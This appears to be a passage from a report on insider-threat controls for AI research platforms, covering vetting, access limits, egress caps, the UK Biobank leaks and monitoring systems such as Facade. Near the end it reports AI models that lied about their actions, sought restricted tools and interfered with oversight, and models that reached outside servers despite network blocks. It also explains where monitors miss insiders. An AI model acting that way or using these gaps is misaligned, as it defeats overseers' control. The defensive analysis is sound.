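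Behavioural observation is even harder to transfer. A supervisor may notice that a welder is drunk or exhausted, and that alone prevents accidents. But someone copying a restricted dataset looks like anyone else at a keyboard, and a supervisor may not see a remote user at all. The plants' experience shows that an employer can check and train 1,000 short-term workers in time for a fixed start date, but not that watching those workers catches thieves.

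### The case of Bruce Ivins

American interest in reliability programs for biologists grew out of the anthrax letters of 2001. That September and October, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and at least 17 fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to settle with him for $5.8 million.

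By then, investigators were focusing on Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist who had worked at the institute for more than 20 years. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department announced the following week that he had sent the letters alone, and formally closed the case in 2010.

The FBI linked the letters to a flask of spores in Ivins's care because both contained the same rare genetic variants. Laboratory records also showed that he had worked unusually late at night shortly before the letters were mailed. But more than 100 people had had access to spores from the flask at some time, and no evidence placed Ivins at the postbox. The case never went to trial, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but could not by itself prove where the spores came from.

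Ivins had shown many warning signs. In 2000 he described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague and told a counsellor that he had planned to poison a young woman. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, who studied his medical records with a court's permission, reported in 2011 that the Army could have learned enough to keep him away from anthrax if it had followed up on what he disclosed on official forms. Ron Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, later wrote that nobody had established a motive. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, lists possible motives, including restoring Ivins's standing at work, drawing attention to the threat of biological attack, and profiting from a vaccine patent.

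If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, people around him each knew part of what would have been a serious warning, but nobody put the parts together. The same history may instead have led the FBI to mistake a troubled but innocent man for a murderer. That danger is real, since investigators had earlier wrongly suspected Steven Hatfill. We can't tell from the case whether a formal reliability program would have stopped the attacks, because the Army introduced one for its biological laboratories only afterwards.

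### What two reviews found in 2009

The FBI's announcement led officials to consider a mandatory reliability program for everyone who worked with select agents. They asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of scientists and security specialists, for advice. The board examined seven existing programs, consulted psychologists and intelligence officials, and held a public meeting that drew almost 200 people.

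NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a national personnel reliability program. The board found "little evidence" that checks beyond the existing ones would identify people who posed an insider threat. Psychological tests could detect major mental illness, but finding malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Debt, an affair or many foreign contacts might make someone easier to pressure, but none of these showed that the person would give in. There was also no objective way to turn these results into a decision about reliability.

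NSABB also expected a burdensome program to drive talented young scientists into other fields or countries, and thought it might even increase the risk by isolating the remaining researchers from their colleagues. These were forecasts, and the board did not count scientists who had left. It had received no briefing on what the anthrax investigation had revealed about reliability checks.

The board preferred "engaged leadership", meaning managers who know their staff, take security seriously and encourage people to raise concerns. Many of the people it consulted considered this the best protection, but that was their professional opinion, and nobody had measured whether laboratories with attentive managers had fewer thefts. Engaged leadership costs less and is less intrusive than psychological testing, but it was also unproven by the standard the board applied to those tests.

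The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about screening later that year. Its committee found that integrity tests, which ask about honesty and attitudes to rules, can predict ordinary misconduct at work. No research had linked the results to the kinds of betrayal that worry security officials. The committee also warned that employers who trust a test too much may relax their other precautions.

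The committee was more hopeful about noticing trouble after someone had been hired. Studies of espionage, workplace violence and terrorism had found that perpetrators usually move gradually from an idea to an act and rarely do so without showing signs. Untrained colleagues are likely to miss these signs. The committee therefore recommended training, confidential ways to report a concern, and support that would let people return to work.

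These studies started with people who had done harm and looked back for warning signs. One that Schouten cites examined 49 cases of computer sabotage and found that managers or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in 97 per cent of them. That figure doesn't show how many harmless employees behaved the same way. If one honest person in ten worried a colleague during their stay, a platform with 2,000 arrivals a year would have about 200 harmless people to consider, and very few real culprits.

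### Why later evidence has not settled the question

The government went further than NSABB had advised when it required continuing assessments for Tier 1 work in 2012. Later research has explained more about why people stay silent than about whether these programs prevent harm. Schouten describes a survey by Bell and colleagues at a large energy organisation, in which people said they would be less likely to act on a warning sign if the colleague was senior, if they doubted that their report would stay confidential, or if they did not know how to make one. Many were also unsure whether they had interpreted the behaviour correctly. The survey asked what people would do, and they may behave differently when they know the colleague concerned.

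A direct test of a reliability program would have to be enormous. Suppose one person in 1,000 commits a serious insider act and a program halves that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 people with the program and 47,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Each group would be as large as the certified nuclear force of 2016. The researchers would also have to discover every theft, including those that leave no trace. The lack of proof therefore does not show that the programs fail, but it means that their costs need another justification.

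### Early help and hidden illness

Defenders of these programs can point to benefits other than predicting betrayal. Drug tests identify people who are unfit to work near a reactor that day. Supervisors who know their staff may notice exhaustion or heavy drinking before it causes an accident. Schouten argues that careless insiders are probably more common than malicious ones at nuclear sites and may do as much damage. If that is true, a program could be worthwhile without ever catching a malicious insider.

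Defenders also expect the programs to deter people with something to hide. NSABB acknowledged that deterrence, along with screening by laboratories before people applied, might help explain why so few applicants failed the FBI check. But the failure rate would also be low if almost nobody dangerous had ever wanted the job.

Critics argue that certification can give false comfort. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) examined the American military program. According to Schouten, it describes two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide committed by certified service members within one year at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where about 1,000 people were certified. None involved a nuclear weapon, but the program was supposed to notice people in serious trouble.

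The more damaging criticism is that people who fear losing their work will hide an illness. The best evidence comes from airline pilots, who must also stay medically fit to keep their jobs. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots and reported in 2022 that 56 per cent had at some time avoided health care for fear of losing their medical certificate. Pilots with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but even half that share would be serious. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot whom doctors had declared unfit to work hid his illness from the airline and deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people on board.

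Airline unions have tried to make it safer to ask for help. The National Research Council describes a system in which trained volunteer pilots respond to colleagues' concerns about stress or conflict. The volunteers keep no written records, work independently of management and can refer a pilot to a mental health professional. Managers support the system because it saves them money. The system suits personal difficulties better than suspected theft, where an employer needs evidence and may have a legal duty to act. The Council's committee recognised this tension but did not resolve it.

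On a research platform, the case for helping people early is stronger than for judging their character. A fellow who has accidentally copied a restricted file may be the only person who knows, and probably won't tell the operator unless reporting it is safer than keeping quiet.

### A version for a three-month fellow

An operator could fit a modest program into a three-month stay. It would make most sense for people who can alter unreleased models or copy their weights, such as the 30 users in the two tiers with the broadest access on the 1,000-user example platform.

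Each fellow has a named supervisor on the operator's staff, who meets the fellow every week, in person or by video, and knows what work the fellow has planned. The supervisor should not be the project lead, who has a stake in the fellow's results. A deputy takes over during holidays.

On the first day, the supervisor gives the fellow a half-hour conduct briefing on what the fellow may copy, why nobody may lend an account, and how to report a concern. Examples of reportable concerns should describe conduct, such as asking for a colleague's password or repeatedly opening files unrelated to the project. Shyness, religion, an accent or unusual working hours are not grounds for a report. The fellow also gets a second contact in case the concern is about the supervisor.

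A fellow who promptly reports a mistake, an approach from a competitor or pressure from a government normally keeps their place. The operator may pause the relevant access, but it decides the case within five working days and keeps paying the fellow's stipend in the meantime. A military-style suspension of three months would use up the whole fellowship. The operator should not promise immunity for deliberate theft or sabotage, and should tell fellows this before they report anything.

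In the sixth week, the supervisor and fellow hold a half-hour mid-stay review to check whether the fellow still needs each kind of access. They also discuss any new job offer, outside funding or conflict in the team, and agree on which results the fellow will take home. A job offer should not count as a reason for suspicion.

The fellow can seek confidential help from a counsellor or an independent complaints officer from the first day, even if another institution employs them. The counsellor or officer tells the operator only about an immediate danger, and explains this exception at the start.

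Including preparation and notes, these steps might take three hours of staff time per fellow beyond ordinary supervision. For 30 people in each of four annual intakes, that is 360 hours a year, or about a fifth of a full-time post. Extending the scheme to all 1,000 users in each intake would take 12,000 hours a year, or about seven posts.

The evidence for the five parts varies:

| Part | Evidence | Judgement |
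|---|---|---|
| Named supervisor | Specialists widely recommend engaged managers; no measured effect on theft | Weekly meetings and independence from the project |
| Conduct briefing | Survey evidence that unclear procedures discourage reporting | Half an hour is enough |
| Self-reporting | Pilots avoid care when they fear for their careers | Fellows will disclose more if they expect fair treatment |
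| Mid-stay review | Other schemes hold yearly reviews; no trial of a shorter version | The timing and the questions |
| Route to help | Employers already run such services for health and safety | It will also reduce insider risk |

The program leaves out polygraphs, psychological tests, credit checks and medical records because none has been shown to identify future thieves and all intrude on private life. It also leaves out routine drug tests. These make sense where an impaired worker could injure someone within minutes, but a fellow who trains models at a desk rarely poses that danger.

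## Technical limits on what one person can do

Technical limits can stop a fellow from copying a file between weekly meetings with a supervisor, who may notice a problem but can't prevent the copying. The limits work the same way on a thief, a careless colleague and a stranger with a stolen password. They also slow honest users down, so an operator has to weigh the delay each limit causes.

### Logging in through the home institution

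Many research computers recognise a user by a permanent key, which is a secret file on the user's laptop. Anyone who copies the key can use it until an administrator cancels it. Isambard-AI replaces it with a pass that soon expires, as Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, explain:

1. The project lead invites the researcher, who cannot register without an invitation.
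2. The researcher logs in with their own university account. MyAccessID, a European service, passes the university's confirmation to Isambard-AI.
3. Isambard-AI looks up the researcher's active projects.
4. It issues a certificate, a small file that lets the researcher's laptop connect to those projects for a short time.
5. When the certificate expires, the researcher logs in again.

A thief who copies a 12-hour certificate on Monday morning cannot use it on Tuesday. The researcher's login also fails once the university closes their account. But a doctoral student may finish a three-month project and stay enrolled for years, so each project on Isambard-AI also has its own end date.

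This costs users little. If renewing the certificate takes a minute each morning, a visitor loses an hour over a 60-day stay.

However, the operator relies on each university to check its own members. The international network behind MyAccessID connects thousands of institutions and services, and Alam and colleagues acknowledge that it gives operators little control over the quality of those checks. In 2024, some companies and government bodies, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, were outside the network, so the Isambard team managed accounts for their staff. Contractors and outside evaluators are especially likely to need such accounts. The accounts do not close automatically when an employer dismisses someone, so the operator must track leaving dates itself.

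Short-lived certificates also do little to prevent account lending, since a user who wants to help a colleague can log in and hand over the laptop.

### Keeping projects apart

Isambard-AI gives each user a separate account for every project they work on, with its own username and permissions. A project lead can invite people only to their own project, and ordinary researchers cannot invite anyone.

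Administrators need tighter limits because they can do more damage. Alam and colleagues planned for about 20 administrators, who log in through a separate network with a physical security key. None has an account that controls every part of the system. People outside the Isambard team can also disconnect a user or block access for everyone, which would help if the suspect were a member of the team.

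Barriers between users are harder to build inside the supercomputer. Cloud companies often separate customers by giving each one a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware. Isambard-AI could not readily do this because its users need the full speed of thousands of processors working together. In 2024 the team was still developing stronger separation and encryption inside the machine. Encrypting the fast internal network and shared storage raised concerns about performance. An operator can instead reserve some processors for a sensitive project, but they sit idle whenever the project isn't using them.

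The ByteDance case suggests that teammates also need some protection from each other. A team could allow only a training run's owner and the project lead to change it. But if the run crashes while the owner is ill, colleagues have to wait for the lead.

### A second person for weights and shared code

Two-person approval prevents one user from taking a sensitive action alone. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's use of this rule in June 2024. Researchers had to request access to the storage that held model weights through an internal tool called AccessManager, and more than one person had to approve. Access expired after a set time unless the researcher renewed it. Changes to the code that ran the research infrastructure also needed several approvals.

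Anthropic adopted a similar rule for model weights in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* lists the rule among more than 100 security controls, along with a restriction that lets staff computers run only approved programs. That restriction could delay a visitor who brings specialist software from another laboratory, so the operator should ask what they need before they arrive.

If one user in 1,000 is malicious and the system picks an approver at random, the chance that the requester and approver are both malicious is about one in a million. In practice, approvers know the people who ask them and may agree without looking closely. Someone using a colleague's account could also approve their own request. Requiring a physical key for each approval would make this harder.

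A fellow who needs the weights will get permission to open them and could then try to copy them elsewhere. The operator should therefore require a separate approval for moving weights out of their usual storage, which few researchers ever need to do.

The rule takes little time to apply to weights. If the five people with access on the 1,000-user example platform each renew it weekly for 50 weeks a year, and each request takes an approver ten minutes, the total is about 42 hours a year. Users can avoid most of the delay by applying a day or two before their permission expires.

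Shared code changes much more often. A team that makes 20 changes a day, each needing a 15-minute review, uses five hours of reviewers' time daily. Programmers often review each other's code for bugs anyway, so security adds only part of that time. A change finished at five o'clock may still wait until morning for review.

OpenAI allowed exceptions when research required them, with other safeguards in place. It also tried to stop people from asking for more access than they needed. Users described the resource they wanted, GPT-4 suggested a set of permissions, and a person checked the suggestion. Neither company's account gives the number of requests approvers refused or any evidence that the rule stopped a theft.

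### Signed records of changes

When a model starts behaving strangely, the operator needs to know who changed its code or training data. A signed record of changes is harder to fake than an ordinary log, which users could alter to hide what they did if they can edit it.

Each time a user changes a file, the platform calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would differ if even one word of the file did. The user signs the hash with a private digital key. The platform then stores the signature and the time in a log that users can add to but cannot edit.

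A signed record of who added each document makes tampering easier to repair. If the team suspects one contributor, it can list every document that person added and retrain the model without those documents, even if too few are poisoned to find by sampling.

Signed records can also clear an innocent person. At ByteDance, the accused intern blamed another intern. Signed records would have shown whose key was used to sign each change, although the culprit could have used someone else's key. They would not have warned the team in advance, because people can sign harmful changes as easily as useful ones.

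Hashing a terabyte of data takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, and keeping old versions takes up storage. An operator can limit both the hashing time and the storage by signing only the datasets, models and code that several people rely on, and leaving temporary files alone.

### How long a theft takes

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits in 2025 around the systems that hold its model weights. Weight files are very large, so a thief must either send data unusually fast, which can trigger an alarm, or keep sending it for a long time.

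The time needed to copy a file off the platform is the file's size divided by the speed of the connection. At 10 megabits a second, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about nine days, and a 5-gigabyte dataset takes about 67 minutes.

| What someone takes | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Large weights file | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter of the size | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
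| Research dataset | 5 gigabytes | 67 minutes |
| Written description of a training method | 100 kilobytes | Less than a tenth of a second |

The limit therefore protects large weights but not small datasets or written secrets. It also works only if somebody responds to the alarm. Developers often compress weights by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality. A thief who did this and began the transfer at six on a Friday evening would finish before staff returned on Monday morning.

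A patient thief could stay well below the limit and still copy the full terabyte. At 1 megabit a second, this would take 93 days, about the length of a three-month stay. The operator therefore also needs to cap the total each user can copy. With a cap of 50 gigabytes per stay, copying the whole file would require 20 users.

Low limits on transfer speed make honest users wait. A visitor with 200 gigabytes of results would need almost two days to download them at 10 megabits a second. If 1,000 users shared that connection, each could download only about 108 megabytes a day. A strict shared limit is more practical around the few machines that hold model weights. Elsewhere, the operator can set looser limits and let users book a large transfer before they leave.

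Anthropic did not publish its speed limit in the announcement. It said the work had taught it more about how data left its systems. It wanted limits low enough that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, and it also planned to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI's 2024 design for its research environment let programs connect only to approved internet addresses. This would stop someone from sending files to a personal storage account, unless the storage service was approved. But researchers need some outside services, including code-sharing sites, and people can put data there too, a problem that has affected UK Biobank's volunteers.

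### Trusted research environments and the Five Safes

For small, sensitive datasets, the operator has to check which data is leaving the platform as well as how much, which is the purpose of a trusted research environment.

British operators often plan these systems around the Five Safes, a set of rules that grew out of work at the Office for National Statistics in 2003. UK Biobank had adopted the rules, but its version of the last one left a gap:

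| Rule | Question for the operator | UK Biobank's approach before the 2026 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Approved only health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Checked their backgrounds and employers |
| Safe data | Could someone recognise a person in the records? | Removed names, addresses and other identifying details |
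| Safe settings | Can data leave the system where people use it? | Relied on contracts, then moved most work to its own platform in 2024 |
| Safe outputs | Do the results reveal anything about individuals? | Reviewed researchers' publications |

Output checks should happen before a file leaves the platform, because by the time a publication reaches a reviewer, the researcher has already taken the underlying files out. The checker might approve a graph or a set of averages but refuse a table with one row per volunteer. Small totals can also identify someone, as when a table shows a single patient with a rare disease in one village.

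In March 2026, the campaign group medConfidential said that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking" (*Annex 4 UK Biobank*, 2026). UK Biobank learned of the sale listings a month later.

### How approved researchers exposed UK Biobank's data

Between 2012 and 2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded UK Biobank data to their own computers. UK Biobank then moved most work to its own platform and blocked downloads of its original files. Researchers could still download files they had created, because journals require them to publish results. The platform could not distinguish results from a modified copy of the volunteers' records. UK Biobank relied only on its rules and compulsory training to prevent researchers from downloading such copies.

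On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity found three listings that appeared to offer volunteers' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

UK Biobank's analysts used coded participant numbers in the sellers' samples to work out which projects had received the data. In two cases, the hospitals blamed people who had borrowed colleagues' accounts. In the third, a screenshot matched one project's data but the dataset matched another's. UK Biobank had not explained this mismatch when its committee reported in June. It also could not independently verify much of what the hospitals had told it.

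Most known accidental leaks happened when researchers included data with code they shared on GitHub, a public website. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, The Guardian found dozens of exposures, including one file with hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. The Next Web reported that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices in the second half of 2025.

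A check on the platform cannot recover data that researchers have already downloaded. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects still held copies of UK Biobank data under their agreements. Around 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. UK Biobank's committee recommended audits to find out whether these institutions had deleted the data.

### What the repairs cost

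UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and stopped all running analyses. Researchers mostly accepted the need for the closure but reported missed or threatened deadlines for theses, conferences and funded projects. The charity agreed to pay for storage and for the computing jobs it had interrupted.

UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers to run an audit tool on new files before posting them to GitHub, and to register their public accounts with the charity. These steps take little time and address carelessness, but they won't stop someone who intends to leak data.

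Checking results takes much more staff time. UK Biobank estimated that it would need more than 80 full-time staff to check them by hand. At about 1,700 working hours each, that is nearly five hours a year for each of the 28,582 researchers it emailed about the closure. A smaller platform could manage with fewer staff, but if a check took a week, a visitor on a three-month stay would have to finish the work a week early.

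UK Biobank therefore plans to automate most of the work. In *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Collins (2026), told researchers to expect a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first. Manual checks with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. In the committee's more detailed timetable, the automated checker would be ready between April and June. UK Biobank extended every project by six months to make up for the closure.

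Some users were still waiting on 14 September, after 144 days. A visitor could have started and finished a three-month placement in that time without using the platform, and an extension would be little help once their contract had ended.

On 13 November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen the platform in phases. It would check the identity, qualifications and data management ability of researchers and institutions, and look for misuse more actively. Staff planned to brief users in Manchester on 16 December about the phased reopening and what they could take off the platform, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026). UK Biobank had also stopped accepting applications for new projects, but hoped to start accepting them again late in the year.

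An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered blocking downloads of individual records the most important change, because the old system had depended on trust. The export check should stop anyone from exporting a whole dataset as a results file, even through a borrowed account. It cannot stop someone from photographing a screen, but copying one table on 500,000 people at 50 rows a screen would take 10,000 photographs.

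AI models are harder to check than tables. UK Biobank's committee warned that a model trained on volunteers' records might reproduce some of them if asked the right questions. A checker cannot tell what a model has memorised by looking at its weights. An operator could keep such models inside the closed system and let researchers query them there, though this would make the work harder for other teams to reproduce.

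### Agents working under a visitor's account

Visitors increasingly use agents to write code, run experiments and sort data. The permissions an agent inherits from its user may be much broader than the task requires.

Under Isambard-AI's 2024 design, an agent running inside a supercomputer job uses the visitor's account for one project. An agent on the visitor's laptop may be able to use the login certificate, which covers all of that person's active projects. If someone with three projects asks a laptop agent to tidy the files in one, it could accidentally delete files in all three.

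The logs may not show whether a user or their agent took an action. An honest fellow whose agent copies a restricted file by mistake could therefore be accused of stealing it, even though they never saw it happen. A thief could also copy the file and blame the agent.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat AI models with access to sensitive systems as a source of insider risk. Because insider risk includes unintentional harm, a model could pose it without having human motives. In tests, models have lied about what they had done, tried to gain access to restricted tools and interfered with human oversight. The memo acknowledges that behaviour in artificial, adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use. It recommends testing models in realistic settings, monitoring them continuously and adding controls in case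 testing and monitoring both fail.

The concern became less theoretical the following month, in July 2026, when OpenAI models reached servers belonging to Hugging Face. Two years earlier, OpenAI had described a network that blocked unapproved connections, so either those restrictions did not cover this work or the models got around them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access in its research clusters, then reviewed each kind of work before restarting it. The company strengthened the barriers around programs that run model-written code, and designed its network so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet. It also cut back permissions that stayed active when nobody needed them.

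To make these changes, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and a significant amount of other work was still on hold in mid-August. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covered. OpenAI was responding partly to the incident and partly to worries about the hacking abilities of a forthcoming model, Astra.

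A research platform can reduce the risk by giving each agent its own account, linked to the visitor's. The logs would then show whether the visitor or the agent acted, and who was responsible for the agent. For a data-cleaning task, the agent might be allowed to read one dataset and write to one folder until the task ends. It should never have more access than the visitor, and it should not be able to add users, change permissions or act as the second person in a two-person approval.

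A visitor who starts four agent tasks a day and takes five minutes to choose permissions for each will spend 20 hours doing so over a 60-day stay. An agent that needs extra access at night may sit idle until someone can approve it in the morning. The operator can save most of this time by offering ready-made permissions for common tasks and asking for individual approval only when an agent needs restricted data or unreleased models.

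## Monitoring use and judging the alerts

Even with technical limits, users can do anything their permissions allow, including opening files they do not need or asking a model for dangerous instructions. To notice such behavior, an operator needs usage monitoring: recording what people do on the platform and reviewing the records. Google's late discovery of Linwei Ding's uploads showed that recording alone is not enough.

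### What the records can reveal

| Record | Harm it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, with time, device and network address | A stolen or lent account | A user who logs in and hands over the laptop |
| Files opened, changed or copied | Snooping, tampering, preparation for theft | Theft of files the user needs for work |
| Jobs run, with owner and processor time | Cryptocurrency mining, interference with a colleague's training run | Misuse inside an approved job |
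| Prompts and outputs | Attempts to get dangerous help from a model | A harmful request split into innocent-looking parts |
| Data leaving the platform | Copying of weights, datasets or code | Photographs of a screen, methods someone remembers |
| Door entries | Visits to rooms unrelated to a person's work | Someone who follows a colleague through the door |

Most of these records mean little on their own. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) describes a simulated company built for testing detection software. One of its insiders copies files to a local folder on the first night, compresses them on the second and moves them to a cloud storage folder on the third. Each step could be routine file management, and someone would have to read all three records together to recognise the theft.

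An operator has to connect records from different systems to the same person. That takes some work on a platform like Isambard-AI, which gives each user a separate username for every project.

### Fixed rules and comparison with normal behaviour

A fixed rule is a condition that staff write in advance, and the software raises an alert whenever a record meets it. A rule might cover anyone who sends more than 50 gigabytes off the platform in a day or tries to open the weights folder without permission. Rules are easy to explain to users, and an analyst can quickly see why an alert appeared.

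*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the detection system that Google has used against insiders since 2018. According to the paper, explicit rules are excellent for catching known kinds of misconduct, but it is nearly impossible to maintain a set of rules that covers everything an insider might do. Rules also need constant upkeep because, as *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes, they produce more false alarms as systems and working habits change.

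Alternatively, software can learn what is normal from past records, score each new action or day by how unusual it is, and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Many of these systems use counts, such as the number of files opened per day. Kantchelian and colleagues rejected counting because a thief may need only one document, such as the design of a new chip.

Facade instead checks whether a person and a file belong together. It describes the person by their job and the colleagues they work with, and the file by the people who have used it before. Google trained it on a year of ordinary activity, which it assumed was almost all honest. To create examples of suspicious access, the training program paired people at random with files that others had opened. Under some simplifying assumptions, a system trained this way ranks each access by a ratio called lift:

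P(file | person's context) / P(file)

Lift is a file's share of accesses by people in a given position, divided by its share of accesses by everyone. Suppose a genetic dataset accounts for 1 per cent of all file accesses. If it accounts for 20 per cent of accesses by geneticists, their lift is 20, and the software ignores them. If it accounts for 0.01 per cent of accesses by people who work on image recognition, their lift is 0.01, and an access by one of them would get a high anomaly score. A researcher with an obscure speciality therefore does not attract alerts just for working on a file that few others use.

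### Why temporary users are hard to monitor

A new arrival has no past behaviour on the platform. Software that needs 30 working days of records to learn someone's habits would spend half of a three-month stay learning. If the user misbehaves from the first day, the software will treat the misconduct as normal.

A visitor's work also changes quickly for legitimate reasons. They might read documentation in the first week, run small tests in the third, run jobs on hundreds of processors in the eighth and copy their results in the last. Each new stage looks like a sharp change in behaviour from the week before.

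Legitimate research can look exactly like misuse, as when a safety researcher sends a model hundreds of dangerous requests to find out whether it refuses. *ADR* (2026) reports that, at a company that monitored its staff's AI agents, 34 per cent of the alerts that reached human reviewers were real problems, most often exposed passwords or keys. Another 17 per cent correctly identified risky behaviour that turned out to be harmless, mainly work by the company's own security testers. The remaining 49 per cent were false alarms, largely from long, complicated sessions such as analysing a large body of code. Security testing and long coding sessions are everyday work on an AI research platform, so the share of harmless alerts there could well be higher.

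### Peers, work plans and decoys

An operator can compare a newcomer with people on similar projects. Google's Facade system compares each person with the people they meet, review code with or share a manager with, and Google does not have to retrain it when somebody joins. A visitor in their first week has few meetings and no code reviews, so a research platform would have to start by comparing them with their project team and their supervisor's other fellows. The method is weakest for someone whose project is unlike anyone else's.

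Peer comparison can also hide a bad habit that a whole team shares. Facade discards an alert when several people with similar colleagues do similar things at about the same time, on the reasoning that they probably share a business purpose. This greatly reduced false alarms from internal websites. But if everyone on a project posts restricted data along with their code, as some UK Biobank researchers did by accident, their behaviour will look normal.

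A more direct method is a work plan, in which users list the datasets and models they need, how much computing they expect to use, and any tests that could look alarming before they start work. If a fellow has declared that they will send dangerous requests to a particular model for two weeks, an analyst can close the resulting alerts in minutes. But a dishonest user can write a plan that makes a theft look like declared work, so no plan should switch off the alerts for moving model weights.

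If a supervisor takes 15 minutes to review each plan, reviewing plans from all 4,000 people who use the 1,000-user example platform in a year would take 1,000 hours. Asking for plans only from users who can reach unreleased models, of whom there are 150 at any one time, would take 150 hours a year. The other users mostly work with public models and have less need to explain their plans.

Decoy files need no baseline. The operator creates a file with a tempting name and no legitimate use, such as fake model weights, and gets an alert when anyone opens it. Decoys work well against intruders using stolen accounts, because a stranger has to look around to find anything valuable. They will not catch someone who steals only from their own project. Backup software and agents told to read every file in a directory will also open decoys, so the analyst has to check what opened the file before suspecting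 the account's user.

### Scores on simulated companies

Companies rarely share records of real employees, so most researchers test detectors on a synthetic dataset known as CERT, after the group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes it. In *Bridging the Gap* (2013), Glasser and Lindauer describe how they generated it for a US defence research programme. They simulated logins, emails, web visits, and file and removable-drive use in a large organisation over 500 days, then added insiders based on advice from counter-intelligence experts. In one scenario, an employee whose colleagues have lost their jobs becomes less punctual and uploads documents to a personal storage account.

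*Insight-LLM* (2025) describes two widely used versions, one with 70 insiders among 1,000 employees and the other with 99 among 2,000. Insiders therefore make up 5 to 7 per cent of staff, a far higher share than in the examples used so far for a research platform.

*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, tested four detectors on CERT and on richer data produced by AI agents playing the staff of three small organisations. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are attacks with the share of attacks that the detector flags. The detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT, and between 0.69 and 0.82 on the richer data.

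The detectors did much worse when the team trained them on CERT and tested them on the new data. Three of the four flagged every case as an attack. An operator who bought a detector because of its CERT results could see similarly poor performance, since the platform's users will differ from CERT's simulated staff at least as much as those in the new data do.

Five security experts also rated samples of the records for realism. CERT averaged 1.78 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for a small dataset from a competition between real students. The experts complained mainly that much of CERT's text is random and meaningless. Kantchelian and colleagues add that simulated staff behave too predictably, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in a large company.

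Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged these limits, writing that some of the human behaviour in their simulation came from their own "unvalidated but plausible" theories. They wrote that the data could at best show that a detector finds threats matching the data makers' ideas of malicious and normal behaviour. For example, the data could confirm that a detector finds the heaviest users of removable drives, but not that heavy users are more likely to be thieves.

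The newer simulation has its own flaw, because about 30 per cent of its test cases were attacks. On the simulated technology company, 89 per cent of the cases that the most precise detector flagged were attacks, but its results imply that it also flagged roughly one honest case in 20. At that rate, almost every alert would be false on a platform where attacks are rare.

Many CERT studies report the share of attacks found without accounting for the false alarms an analyst would have to read, according to *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026). *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) does count false alarms, although it mistakenly describes CERT as data from a real company. On the 1,000-employee version of CERT, a system of rules and thresholds raised about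 80 false alarms a day. Requiring several kinds of evidence to agree before raising an alert cut that to about six.

### A field test at Google

The best field evidence comes from Google, where Kantchelian and colleagues asked 15 employees to spend two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal work, using only the access they already had. Their targets included unpublished AI research and model weights. The Facade detection system had to pick out these employees' searches from the ordinary activity of more than 100,000 people.

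When analysts had time to audit ten people a day, Facade flagged three or four of the 15 attackers for audit. The test assumed that an analyst who audited an attacker would recognise the attack, so the real figure could be lower. Google accepts a high miss rate because it has other defences and because analysts would ignore a system that gave them too many alerts. In its first weeks of use, Facade also found several malicious incidents that nobody had suspected, though Google has not published the details.

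The volunteers were permanent staff with an interest in security, and they were deliberately searching outside their own area. Facade cannot detect someone who steals files that are directly relevant to their job. It was already in use when Ding copied files about Google's data centres, and his job entitled him to see those files. No public account explains how Facade scored him, but he fits the type of insider it would miss, as would a fellow who takes their own team's training method.

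### Language models that read logs

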